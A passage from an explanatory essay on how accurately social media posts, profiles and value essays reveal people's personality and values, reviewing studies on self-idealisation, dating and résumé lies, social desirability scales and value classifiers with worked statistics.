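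The researchers saved 133 American Facebook profiles and 103 profiles from similar German networks before mentioning social networks to the owners, so no one could edit their profile first. The owners described themselves on the Big Five personality traits, once as they were and once as they would ideally be. In the American sample, four friends also described each owner. Nine American and ten German students then read the profiles of strangers from their own country and rated the owners' personalities.

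The table shows how the strangers' average ratings correlated with the owners' actual and ideal personalities.

| Trait | Actual personality | Ideal self | Ideal self, allowing for actual personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (being outgoing) | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness (being organised and reliable) | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
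| Neuroticism (being prone to worry) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Openness (curiosity about ideas and art) | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The last column is needed because outgoing people tend to want to be outgoing. A stranger who sees such a person correctly will also agree with that person's ideal, even if the profile contains no flattery. A partial correlation removes this overlap:

(*r*₁ − *r*₂ × *r*₃) ÷ √[(1 − *r*₂²) × (1 − *r*₃²)]

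Here *r*₁ is the correlation between strangers' ratings and the ideal self, *r*₂ the one between strangers' ratings and actual personality, and *r*₃ the one between ideal and actual personality. For openness, *r*₃ was 0.33, which gives

(0.24 − 0.41 × 0.33) ÷ √[(1 − 0.41²) × (1 − 0.33²)] = 0.12

The team reported 0.11, and the difference is due to rounding. None of the five partial correlations was statistically significant. When the team instead controlled for the ideal self, actual personality still predicted strangers' impressions of every trait except neuroticism.

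Strangers judged openness and extraversion best, but even these judgments were only modestly accurate. If scores follow a bell curve, someone whose ratings correlate with them at *r* can pick the higher-scoring of two random people with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For extraversion, the strangers' combined ratings would be right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stranger, whose ratings correlated with extraversion at only 0.25, would be right 58% of the time.

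The test can also miss some kinds of self-flattery. If all profile owners exaggerate equally, the correlations don't change. The test relies on people having different ideals, too. If nearly everybody wants to be calm, ideal ratings of calmness hardly vary and can't predict much, however hard people try to look calm. In *Personality 2.0* (2009), Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's press release about the study, Back leaves open whether people don't try to look good or are "trying and failing to pull it off".

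### When the benchmark may flatter too

Self-deception can make strangers look more accurate than they are. If an owner's profile and questionnaire are flattering in the same way, a stranger who believes the profile will be counted as accurate. The German benchmark used only self-reports, so it can't correct for this. The American benchmark also included reports from friends, and the team found no significant difference between the two countries. That is mildly reassuring, but each sample had little more than a hundred people, so the team could have missed a moderate difference.

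An earlier study, *e-Perceptions* (Vazire and Gosling, 2004), kept the two benchmarks separate. Eleven students rated the personalities of 89 people from their personal websites. Averaged over the Big Five, the students' ratings correlated at 0.31 with the website owners' self-reports and at 0.39 with reports by people who knew the owners well. If the websites had merely conveyed their owners' flattering views of themselves, we would expect the ratings to correlate more strongly with the self-reports. The comparison slightly favours the acquaintances, because each owner usually had two of them and an average of two reports is more reliable than one.

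Most of the acquaintances had seen the website, so they might have repeated what they read there. Vazire and Gosling found almost the same agreement for those who hadn't seen it, but there were only 13 of them. Of the 385 website authors they contacted, 89 took part, and people with a misleading website may have been less willing to take part.

Unlike the later study, this one found idealisation, for extraversion and agreeableness. Strangers' impressions of agreeableness followed the author's ideal more closely than their actual personality. In a regression that included both, the ideal had a weight of 0.34, while actual agreeableness had a weight of 0.12 that was not statistically significant. Perhaps people can flatter themselves more on a personal website because friends don't write on it. This exception is worrying for anyone interested in benevolence, because agreeableness includes kindness.

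Later findings are less uniform than the 2010 results suggest. *Social media posts may be viewed differently by others* (2023) reports that Qi Wang's team at Cornell University found that readers of Facebook status updates saw the writers differently from how the writers saw themselves. According to Neuroscience News, updates with photos or videos gave a more accurate impression than text alone. This difference matters because the strangers in Back's study saw whole profiles, while a model that infers values from text has only the words.

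Findings about Instagram are similarly mixed. Harris and Bardey (2019), in *Do Instagram Profiles Accurately Portray Personality?*, found that observers' views of account holders differed from the holders' self-reports. SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, describes research in which viewers' judgments matched users' personalities to a considerable degree. Both can be true, since viewers may rank users correctly on a trait but misjudge how strongly each user has it.

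People who manage their image may also give readers less information about themselves. *Modeling Self-Disclosure in Social Networking Sites* reports that, in a collection of almost nine million Facebook status updates, people who scored lower on a questionnaire measure of impression management disclosed more about themselves. Accuracy could therefore be much lower for the most image-conscious users than the average across all users.

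### Posts and text messages from the same people

Facebook posts usually reach many people at once, while text messages usually go to one person. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, collected both from the same 120 American adults, so any differences between the posts and the messages could not come from comparing different groups of people.

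People wrote more about leisure on Facebook than in text messages, and used more emotional words, such as "love" and "happy". In text messages, they more often addressed the other person as "you", said thanks, agreed to things and confirmed plans. Some of this reflects what each medium is for, since people usually make plans by text message rather than in Facebook posts.

Liu and colleagues then applied models that earlier researchers had trained on other people's Facebook posts. These models are old by today's standards. The word-based models estimate a trait by adding up weights for the words and topics a person uses. The others use RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to turn the text into a list of numbers, from which a simple formula estimates the trait. The table gives the correlations between the models' estimates and people's questionnaire answers.

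| Estimate | Word-based, Facebook | Word-based, texts | RoBERTa, Facebook | RoBERTa, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Stress | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

None of the differences between Facebook and text messages in this table was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two platforms give similar estimates of mental health. Only the estimates of age and gender were significantly less accurate from text messages than from Facebook. The correlation for age was 0.68 from Facebook and 0.45 from text messages, and the model identified gender correctly for 91% of people from Facebook and 80% from text messages.

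A difference that isn't significant may still be large. To see how uncertain the 0.29 for depression is, one can use Fisher's transformation, which stretches the correlation scale so that the margin of error depends only on the number of people:

artanh(0.29) ± 1.96 ÷ √(120 − 3) = 0.299 ± 0.181

Converted back into correlations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.45, so text messages could reveal anything from almost nothing about depression to more than Facebook appeared to.

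The comparison between the platforms is almost as uncertain. The same people supplied both kinds of text, so its margin of error depends on how closely the two estimates agree. If they correlate at 0.5, the true difference for the word-based depression model could lie anywhere from about 0.10 in favour of text messages to 0.24 in favour of Facebook. Liu and colleagues would have needed well over a thousand participants to narrow that to within 0.05 either way. The RoBERTa results for depression don't look very equal either. A model with a correlation of 0.25 would identify the more depressed of two people 58% of the time, while one with a correlation of 0.08 would do so only 53% of the time.

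The comparison may also have favored Facebook. The models were trained on Facebook text, and the typical participant supplied about 12,800 words from Facebook but only 3,600 from text messages. The amount of text probably matters a great deal. In *Facebook versus Twitter*, Jaidka, Guntuku and Ungar (2018) studied people who used both platforms and found that models trained on Facebook posts predicted age, gender, stress and empathy better than models trained on tweets. When the researchers used equal amounts of text, the advantage disappeared.

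A model can also be less accurate on another platform. *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety* (2019) describes a depression model whose correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.32 on Facebook but only 0.12 when the researchers applied it to a separate group of Twitter users.

Liu and colleagues also trained new models on their own participants. Surprisingly, a model trained on text messages predicted depression better from Facebook posts (a correlation of 0.32) than from text messages (0.09). This may be partly an artefact of the testing method. When the researchers tested a model on the kind of text it had learned from, they left the person being predicted out of the training data. They don't describe doing so when they tested it on the other kind. If they trained and tested on the same 120 people, the model could have learned personal habits of wording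 that appear in both kinds of text, which would inflate the correlations across platforms.

People could come across differently in the two sources even if both were equally accurate. Two estimates can each correlate at 0.3 with a questionnaire and still disagree about most people, because each can be wrong about different people. Jaidka and colleagues found that the same users disclosed more about family, personal concerns and emotions on Facebook, and more about their needs, drives and ambitions on Twitter. A model of values could easily rank achievement higher for someone's tweets than for their Facebook posts, even if both were equally good for estimating stress.

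More recent models don't need training on thousands of questionnaires. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without being shown any examples, estimated the Big Five from Facebook status updates with an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reports. Those models are also old now. Koo and colleagues' newer work on private chats compares how the same people write in different chats, but doesn't compare their chats with their public posts.

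Modest accuracy also makes it hard to measure how much any one person idealises themselves. Scientific American's *The Benefits of Being Yourself Online* describes research that compared more than 10,000 Facebook users' questionnaire answers with a computer's predictions from their posts and the pages they followed. A gap between the two could mean that someone presents a false picture, or that the prediction was wrong even though the profile was honest. With correlations of around 0.3, prediction error would account for much of the gap.

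### Height, weight and job titles

Verifiable facts are a better benchmark than questionnaires because they don't depend on the writer's own account. Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008), in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, invited 80 users of dating sites in New York to a laboratory, measured and weighed them, and read their ages from their driving licences. The advertisements for the study did not mention deception.

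Most of these daters (81%) gave at least one inaccurate figure in their profile. Toma and colleagues counted a height as inaccurate if it was off by more than half an inch, a weight if it was off by more than five pounds, and an age if it was off at all. 60% of the daters misstated their weight, 48% their height and 19% their age. Most errors were small, averaging about three quarters of an inch, nine pounds and half a year, but one dater misstated their height by three inches and another weighed 35 pounds more than claimed. Men tended to overstate their height and women to understate their weight.

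Most of these errors would make little difference to a model. Profile height and gender together accounted for about 96% of the variation in measured height, so the profiles were very informative even though nearly half the heights were wrong. But people further from the average height or weight misreported more.

Toma and colleagues asked the daters to rate the accuracy of each item in their profiles, to find out whether they knew about the errors. Daters whose items were further from the truth rated them as less accurate, and the researchers conclude that the errors were deliberate. The evidence is strong for age, with a correlation of −0.73, but weaker for weight (−0.30) and height (−0.22), and some daters may not have known their measurements.

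The profiles also covered politics and religion, the items closest to values, but Toma and colleagues could not check these. The daters rated their accuracy on them at 4.73 and 4.81 out of 5. They rated their accuracy on height at 4.66, but almost half of the heights were wrong by more than half an inch. A high self-rating is therefore weak evidence that what they wrote about politics was true.

People who use dating sites hope to meet, which discourages them from lying. In *The Effect of Linkedin on Deception in Resumes* (2012), Guillory and Hancock tested what happens when a claim becomes more public. They asked 119 students to apply for a well-paid consulting job whose requirements most of them could hardly meet, and offered $100 for the best-fitting application. They randomly assigned each student to write an ordinary résumé, a private LinkedIn profile or a public one. Afterwards, the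 researchers explained the study's purpose and asked the students to point out their own lies. Nobody checked the claims against facts, so the counts include only lies that students noticed and admitted.

| Average number of lies | Ordinary résumé | Private LinkedIn profile | Public LinkedIn profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job responsibilities | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Interests | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
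| All lies | 2.81 | 2.76 | 3.02 |

Making profiles public didn't reduce lying overall. Students with public profiles lied less about their responsibilities and more about their interests. A former employer could contradict lies about responsibilities, but hardly anyone could contradict lies about interests. The evidence for fewer lies about responsibilities is weak because the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test. The increase in lies about interests is clearer but based on small numbers, about 15 lies from 41 students with public profiles compared with about 8 from the other 78. The profiles were also new and had no colleagues connected to them yet.

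One of the admitted lies was nearly about values. A student had written that marketing was the best fit, but later admitted having no interest in marketing, only in the high salary.

### From checkable facts to values

If the risk of contradiction keeps people honest, statements about values should be less reliable than statements about height or job titles, because they are harder to check. A first date can see that a man isn't six feet tall, but Marit's colleagues can't look up how much generosity matters to her or see that she puts the flat first.

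However, other people can see someone's values to some extent. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, asked people to rate the values of somebody they knew well. These ratings typically correlated with that person's own at 0.47 to 0.50, about the same as the 0.51 for the Big Five. So a close friend might well contradict Marit if she claimed a value she never acted on. But these raters knew the person offline, so their success doesn't show that a stranger could do as well from a profile.

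The best evidence that strangers could infer values from a profile comes from openness, a trait that Vazire and Gosling describe as reflecting a person's interests, preferences and values. Strangers judged openness better than any other trait from personal websites, with a correlation of 0.63 against the combined reports of the sites' authors and their acquaintances, and it showed no sign of idealisation. People reveal openness by listing the books and music they like, and a model might learn from the same lists how much they value self-direction. It's less obvious what they would list to show how they rank security against benevolence. The strangers in these studies also judged one trait at a time, so they never had to work out anybody's priorities.

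Researchers could repeat Back's study with values by asking strangers to rate profile owners on Schwartz's ten values and comparing those ratings with ratings from the owners and their friends. The ideal self would be harder to handle, because when Marit writes in her private note that she would like to be more generous, the wish is itself some evidence that she values generosity. If researchers statistically removed her ideal as mere flattery, they might remove part of the value they were trying to measure.

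## Value questionnaires, value essays and reported behaviour

Researchers who infer values from text usually check their estimates against a questionnaire in which people rate their own values, even though people may flatter themselves on the questionnaire too.

Two questionnaires are commonly used to measure Schwartz's ten values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 items from −1 to 7 for importance as a guiding principle in their lives. The PVQ, which Koo and colleagues gave their participants, is less direct. People can admit to valuing power without using the word, by saying that they resemble somebody who wants a lot of money and expensive things. Schwartz proposed this kind of questionnaire for the European Social Survey, which covers many countries. In *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), he argues that earlier surveys mostly asked about attitudes to religion, politics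 or work, which gave a piecemeal picture of what people value.

Some people rate everything highly, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their score on each value, a step called centring. Suppose Marit gives benevolence 5.5 and averages 5 across all the items, while Jonas gives it 4 and averages 3. Their centred scores are 0.5 and 1. Relative to their other values, benevolence is therefore a higher priority for Jonas than for Marit, even though she rated it higher.

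### Flattery or a real wish for harmony

Centring doesn't help if people inflate only the values that make them look good. To detect this, psychologists have added social desirability scales, which consist of claims too good to be likely, like those in the questionnaires Paulhus analysed. Somebody who agrees with many claims such as "I don't gossip about other people's business" is assumed to be exaggerating, as Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott explain in *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (2021). The best known of these scales is the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which has 33 items.

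Some people who say they never gossip are telling the truth. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether high scores on social desirability scales reflect a habit of giving flattering answers (style) or real differences in character (substance).

Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues (1997), in *Value priorities and social desirability*, worked out what each view implies for values. If high scorers tend to describe themselves flatteringly, they should rate values in general as more important and shift their ratings towards whatever the people around them consider important. If high scorers do care about getting along with others, they should put more weight on conformity, security, benevolence and tradition. They should put less weight on hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, achievement and power, which can disturb conventions and social harmony.

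The researchers gave the Marlowe–Crowne scale and a value survey to 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students. The predictions about substance held in both groups. There was weak evidence that high scorers on the scale rated all values more highly, but centring would remove this effect anyway. There was no evidence that they adopted the values of those around them. Danioni and Barni (2021), in *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, found similar results for impression management among 224 Italians, but not for self-deceptive enhancement.

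A later study suggests that this evidence is weaker than it first seems. In *Values assessment for personnel selection*, Anglim, Molloy and colleagues (2022) compared the PVQ answers of 7,884 job applicants, who have an obvious reason to look good, with those of 1,806 people of similar age, gender and country who were not applying for a job. The table shows the applicants' answers next to the predictions that Schwartz and colleagues derived from real concern for harmony.

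| Value | Predicted for people with high desirability scores, if the scores reflect substance | Job applicants compared with non-applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Higher | Considerably higher |
| Security | Higher | Higher |
| Benevolence | Higher | Higher |
| Tradition | Higher | Higher |
| Universalism | No prediction | Considerably higher |
| Self-direction | Lower | Considerably lower |
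| Power | Lower | Considerably lower |
| Stimulation | Lower | Lower |
| Hedonism | Lower | Lower |
| Achievement | Lower | Lower |

All nine predictions match what the applicants did. People who want to impress an employer therefore describe the same values as people who really care about harmony, so a correlation between desirability scores and those values can't distinguish the two. Schwartz and colleagues' second test of style may also have been too narrow, because it would detect people who copy their neighbours' priorities but might miss applicants who try to guess what an employer wants.

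The applicants and non-applicants were mostly different people, so some of the differences between them could be real. Anglim and colleagues also found that the questions related to one another in largely the same way in both groups. Checking whether answers follow Schwartz's circle would therefore not reveal that applicants had adjusted them to look better.

### Spouses, army trainees and money games

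Testing the same people in different situations separates the two explanations better. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, Lönnqvist and colleagues (2007) tested two groups of army officer trainees, 57 and 62 people, when they applied for their programme and again three years later, when they had nothing to gain. The trainees took desirability scales rather than a value questionnaire. Their scores were generally higher when they were applicants, which reflects style. But those who scored higher than their peers as applicants also tended to do so three years later, which suggests substance too.

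That stability could come from character or from a lasting habit of boasting. Lönnqvist and colleagues therefore ran a third study, of 70 people, in which spouses' reports supported the self-reports on both scales. McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, had earlier compared the self-reports of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses and concluded that the scales measure more substance than style. Perinelli (2026) found that people's desirability scores keep much the same rank order over time and are consistently related to the Big Five traits. However, Lanz and colleagues point out that people often describe those close to them too kindly, so a couple may share the same flattering view.

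Researchers can check desirability scales against behaviour in games played for money, which doesn't depend on anyone's description. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another. Lanz and colleagues pooled 41 samples, totalling 8,980 people who had completed a desirability scale and played this game or a similar one. They reasoned that high scorers should be more generous if the scales measure virtue, and less generous if the scales measure exaggeration. The correlation between desirability scores and generosity was 0.04, which means that using the scores to pick the more generous of two people would give the right answer about 51% of the time.

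Lanz and colleagues conclude from this that the scales measure neither virtue nor exaggeration clearly, and they advise researchers to stop using them. But their prediction that exaggeration would correlate negatively with generosity is questionable. If mean and generous people are equally likely to exaggerate, a perfect measure of exaggeration would have no correlation with generosity. A correlation near zero is therefore stronger evidence against the scales measuring virtue than against their measuring exaggeration, at least for the kind of virtue that shows in sharing money.

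Two further results suggest a mixture. The correlation was 0.07 when the money was imaginary and 0.02 when it was real, as one would expect if some high scorers are generous only when it costs them nothing. Lanz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Müller and Moshagen in which the same people played for imaginary and for real money. Those with higher impression-management scores showed a larger gap between the two games, but they also cheated less on another task. Uziel (2010), in *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*, likewise judged impression-management scales unsatisfactory as measures of response style, and Lanz and colleagues credit him with suggesting that high scorers are good at controlling themselves around other people.

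### How a correction can remove the truth

Some researchers "control for" social desirability by removing whatever part of a value score the desirability score can predict. An invented example with four people shows what this does. Across the four, each extra point on a ten-point desirability scale goes with 0.4 points more benevolence, and the average desirability score is 5. The correction is therefore

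corrected benevolence = reported benevolence − 0.4 × (desirability score − 5)

| Person | Reported benevolence | Desirability score | Corrected benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marit | 6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Jonas | 5 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Ana | 4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Per | 3 | 2 | 4.2 |

Suppose all four answered honestly, and Marit scores 8 on desirability because she really does keep secrets and help people. The correction has moved her from first place to second, behind Jonas, and put Per ahead of Ana. It has also removed 64% of the real variation in benevolence among the four. If Marit had instead boasted on both questionnaires, the corrected scores might be closer to the truth. The numbers would be the same in both cases, so a researcher with only the two questionnaires can't tell whether the correction makes the scores more or less accurate.

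The correction removes a share of the variation equal to the square of the correlation, which is 0.8 in this example. Real correlations are smaller. *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* reports a study of 73 people in which impression management correlated with benevolence at 0.26, universalism at 0.28, achievement at −0.28 and power at −0.36. Correcting those scores would remove between 7% and 13% of the variation in each value. Removing so little limits both the damage to honest answers and the benefit of correcting dishonest ones. *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style* (Connelly and Chang, 2016) notes that using desirability scales has generally failed to make the results of personality questionnaires more valid.

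### Six minutes on values and six on the past week

Questionnaires also limit people to the values on the list. Many people would say that something like being a good mother guides their decisions, but that isn't one of Schwartz's ten values. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) therefore asked people to describe their values in their own words.

They recruited 767 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In random order, participants wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, wrote for at least six minutes about everything they had done in the past seven days, and completed the Schwartz Value Survey.

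The researchers then looked for words that tended to appear in the same essays and treated each cluster as a theme, such as a religious theme made up of "God", "faith" and "church". They found 16 themes in the essays about values and 27 in the essays about the past week, including chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score on a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it, so four empathy words in a 100-word essay give a score of 4%.

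The essays and the survey agreed only weakly. People who used more religious words scored higher on tradition, and people who used more words about honesty scored higher on benevolence. But Boyd and colleagues counted any correlation of 0.1 or more as a link, and even so, about half of the essay themes, including work and decision-making, had no link with any of the ten values.

Boyd and colleagues conclude that the survey misses much of what people consider their values. Their example is a participant whose survey scores, in their view, reveal no particularly strong values, while the essay scores do. But the essay is only 84 words long, so each word counts for 1.19 percentage points. The participant's score on the work theme, 4.76% compared with an average of 1.10%, comes from four words. Judging by the theme's example words, they were "work", "hard" and "best" twice, the second time in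 "hoping for the best". The survey was also more informative than Boyd and colleagues suggest. It put power 1.72 points below the participant's own average, which is a fairly clear sign that this person doesn't care about it.

Short essays would agree poorly with even a perfect questionnaire. If a person's true rate of work words is 2%, nearly one in five of their 84-word essays would contain none. Some of the disagreement in Boyd's study must come from this chance variation, although the essays may also contain values that the survey leaves out.

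### Why the essays seemed to predict behaviour better

In Boyd and colleagues' study, the survey predicted 6 of the 27 behaviour themes in people's accounts of their week, while the themes from the values essays predicted 14.

"Predicted" again means a correlation of at least 0.1. With a correlation of exactly 0.1, you could use two people's value essays to guess which of them wrote more about chores, for example, and be right 53% of the time. The count of 14 means that the essays had slight links with many topics, but it is little evidence of how well they would predict any one of them.

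The essays also had more chances to correlate with behaviour. Sixteen essay themes and 27 behaviour themes make 432 possible correlations, and the survey's ten values make 270. In a sample of 767, about 2.4 of the essay correlations and 1.5 of the survey correlations would pass the threshold by chance alone. This explains only a little of the difference between 14 and 6.

A more serious problem is that the same person wrote both essays, usually in one sitting, and the value and behaviour themes share words. "Child" belongs to the value theme about family and to the behaviour theme about family care, and "friend" also appears in both kinds of theme. A person who simply tends to use the word "friend" would score higher on both a value and a behaviour. Boyd and colleagues describe removing shared words in their later analysis of Facebook posts, but not in this analysis.

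Habits of writing can produce a link even without shared words. Some people write about concrete things and others about feelings, whatever the question. Suppose that such habits account for a tenth of the variation in each score and that the rest of one score is unrelated to the rest of the other. The correlation between them is then

shared variation ÷ total variation = 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.1

which is exactly the threshold for a link. The survey consists of ratings and gets no such help, so the comparison favours the essays from the start.

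Circumstances can have the same effect. A mother of three will probably mention her children both when she writes about her values and when she describes her week. A woman without children may value family just as much but have less childcare to report. Someone who wants to seem devout can also praise faith in one essay and mention church in the other. Both essays went to the same audience, the researchers who were paying for them.

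Boyd and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire with fixed questions about recent behaviour, and they report that its answers corresponded very strongly with the essays about the past week. If the values essays had predicted those answers better than the values survey did, shared wording could not explain the difference. They don't report that comparison, which would still have relied on participants' own accounts of their behaviour.

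### The same themes on Facebook

Boyd and colleagues then counted the words from their 16 value themes in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, each of whom had written at least 200 words. Of these, 1,260 had also completed the Schwartz Value Survey. The agreement between survey and text was weaker than in the essays, as one would expect, since people don't usually write status updates to list their values.

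The researchers extracted a second set of themes from the updates to represent what people did and thought about, such as cooking, sports and severe weather. This time they removed any word that also appeared in a value theme. Again, the value words had many more links with these themes than the survey did.

The measures of values and behaviour are even less independent here than in the first study, because both come from the same posts. Somebody who writes "God" and "Bible" will often write "Jesus" and "pray" as well. Deleting the words that appear on both lists doesn't change this, because the topic is the same. The result shows that people who write about religion use several religious words, but not that valuing religion leads them to do anything. The swearing theme is an exception, because swearing in a post is itself a behaviour.

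The problem is worse for anyone studying self-presentation. If Marit mentions kindness more often because her colleagues are reading, she may also mention the food bank more often for the same reason. Her value score and her behaviour score would then rise together, and a researcher who correlated them would count her exaggeration as evidence that the text measures her values well.

### What people do when somebody measures it

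Sheldon and Krieger (2014) call the values people say are important "talking" and the values they act on "walking". They expect the two to be related but name impression management as one reason they might differ.

*The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* describes the most direct evidence, an experiment by Dentale and colleagues. Participants divided pretend money between themselves and somebody else. They also answered a value questionnaire, reported how they usually behave, and took an Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. If they are quicker when "important" shares a key with words about achievement than with words about benevolence, the researchers infer that achievement matters more to them.

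The questionnaire was related to how people said they behaved but not to how they divided the money. The reaction-time test was related to how they divided the money but not to how they said they behaved. When Dentale and colleagues controlled for social desirability, the link between the questionnaire and self-reported behaviour became weaker. The same concern applies to Boyd's essays, because two self-reports can agree with each other even when neither reflects what the person does.

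This was only one experiment, and the money wasn't real. Someone who cares a great deal about friends and family also has no special reason to give pretend money to a stranger.

Reaction-time tests cannot simply replace questionnaires either, because their results differ between studies. Dentale's participants put achievement and power ahead of benevolence and universalism on the reaction-time measures. Souchon and colleagues used a similar test and found universalism ahead of power. The 73 people in *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* showed no preference, though they ranked benevolence first and power last on the questionnaire. Impression management was not clearly correlated with their reaction times (−0.09 and −0.11), but in a sample that small the true correlations could easily be −0.3 or zero.

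When values and behaviour do match, the values may not have come first. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues note that people can use values to justify an action as well as to guide it. Marit might give 20 euros because the whole office is giving, and then explain the gift to herself and others as generosity. If she wrote an essay about her values that evening, it would closely match what she did, even though those values wouldn't have predicted the gift that morning.

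### Profiles from Reddit comments

More recent projects have replaced word lists with trained classifiers. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) collected 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users. They used a language model to label which of Schwartz's ten values, if any, each comment concerned. They then counted the mentions and treated the values a user mentioned most as the ones that user cared about most.

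The classifier did not distinguish supporting a value from opposing it. If Jonas wrote 50 comments mocking tradition and 10 defending independence, tradition would make up 83% of his profile. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, added a second classifier for whether a post endorses or rejects a value, and applied both to more than six million Reddit posts. Posts in vegan and anti-monarchist forums were very negative about conformity. Counting mentions alone could have made conformity look like a value their members hold.

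Van der Meer and colleagues wanted to know whether people who disagree online have different values. One of their measures of similarity compares how two users rank the ten values:

similarity = 1 − 2 × (number of pairs ranked in opposite order) ÷ 45

Ten values make 45 pairs. If Marit ranks security above benevolence and Jonas does the opposite, they differ on that pair. If they differ on nine pairs in all, their similarity is 1 − (2 × 9)/45 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1 and completely reversed ones give −1.

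The researchers tested whether pairs of users who had disagreed in a discussion had less similar values than pairs who had agreed. They ran 100 versions of the test, with different forums, measures of similarity and minimum numbers of comments. Most versions favoured the conclusion that values were equally similar in both kinds of pair. Only six gave at least moderate evidence that users who disagreed had less similar values, meaning that the data were at least three times as probable if there was a difference as if there was none. Five of the six came from the forum about Black Lives Matter, where users' profiles varied most.

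These results are hard to interpret. Values may have little to do with online arguments, since two people can share a goal and dispute the facts. Or the value profiles may be inaccurate, since the classifier was trained on short moral scenarios and arguments written for other purposes, and the researchers had no labelled Reddit comments to test it on.

Van der Meer and colleagues tried to work around this problem by asking 26 other people to complete the PVQ and say whether they agreed with particular Reddit posts. Most comparisons between those people's questionnaires and the posters' estimated profiles were inconclusive. Nobody in the study had both a questionnaire and an estimated profile, so the researchers could not check any user's profile against that user's own answers. They say the field needs data that includes both for the same people.

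### Readers who see different values in the same post

Like Brady's outrage classifier, value classifiers learn from readers' labels. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers agree about which values a post expresses. They collected 5,211 posts from the Twitter feeds of American users and had 1,079 people rate 30 posts each. After completing some training and passing a short test, readers rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten.

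Even so, Epstein and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.20 between two readers of the same post, and 0.26 between one reader and the average of the others. For example, everyone who read a post saying that not every disability is visible saw concern for other people in it, and none saw tradition. But some thought it strongly expressed humility, because it reminds people not to judge too quickly, while others saw hardly any humility in it.

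The figure of 0.20 makes readers look more divided than they are. If one reader sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent, but their correlation is slightly below zero. The calculation also excluded posts in which both readers saw no values, although they agreed perfectly on those. A plainer measure is the distance between a reader's rating and the average of the other readers' ratings, which was typically 1.1 points on the seven-point scale and ranged from 0.4 for personal security to 1.6 for caring. Caring is part of benevolence, so readers disagreed most about the sort of value that Marit's post expresses.

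Some of the disagreement was related to readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly readers held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read.

The researchers responded by training a model to predict how each reader would label a post, using that reader's answers to 25 test questions. Its predictions correlated with readers' ratings at 0.33, and readers agreed with the model more than with one another. A platform could use the model to predict what a particular user will see in a post, but it doesn't show what the writer values, because nobody asked the writers. If Marit posts that she has finally been promoted, a reader who prizes achievement may label the post as achievement, when she was thinking of the deposit for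 her flat.

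## Looking for signs of self-presentation in the text itself

If the wording of Marit's post showed that she was trying to impress her colleagues, a model could discount the post without knowing anything else about her. Psychologists have looked for such signs in the kinds of words people use, and computer scientists have trained programs to recognise lies in writing.

These researchers were looking for several different things. Marit can care a lot about how a post comes across and still mean what she writes. She may also habitually adjust to whoever is around, but we can't infer much about a particular post from that habit. She is insincere only if she writes something she doesn't believe. A program that detects worry about appearances may therefore be useless for detecting insincerity.

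### Counting words

In the doctoral dissertation *How Does Self-Presentation Concern Relate to Language Use in Online Social Networking?* (2015), Kovaz tested whether people who worry about their image write differently. The participants were 194 Mechanical Turk workers and 117 students, about half Facebook users and half Twitter users. They answered four questions about how much they cared about the impression they made on the site and pasted in up to five of their latest posts, 1,478 in all.

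Participants also wrote a new post about the previous day. Some first saw a reminder that friends and family might see what they post, others saw one about employers, co-workers and teachers, and the rest saw no reminder.

A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) then counted words from fixed lists. Kovaz expected people more concerned about their image to use more first-person pronouns, positive emotion words and words about achievement. Kovaz also expected them to use fewer third-person pronouns, negative emotion words and swear words, and to write less about money, religion and sex. None of these predictions held in either sample. The reminders did not change the words people used or the time they took, typically about a minute.

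The nine failed predictions are weaker evidence against textual signs than they might seem. The posts averaged about 14 words, and well over 80% of participants used no swear words or religious words in any of them. In a sample of 194, the usual statistical test would detect a true correlation of 0.2 about 80% of the time, but a correlation of 0.1 only 28% of the time. Kovaz corrected for running many tests, which lowers those chances further.

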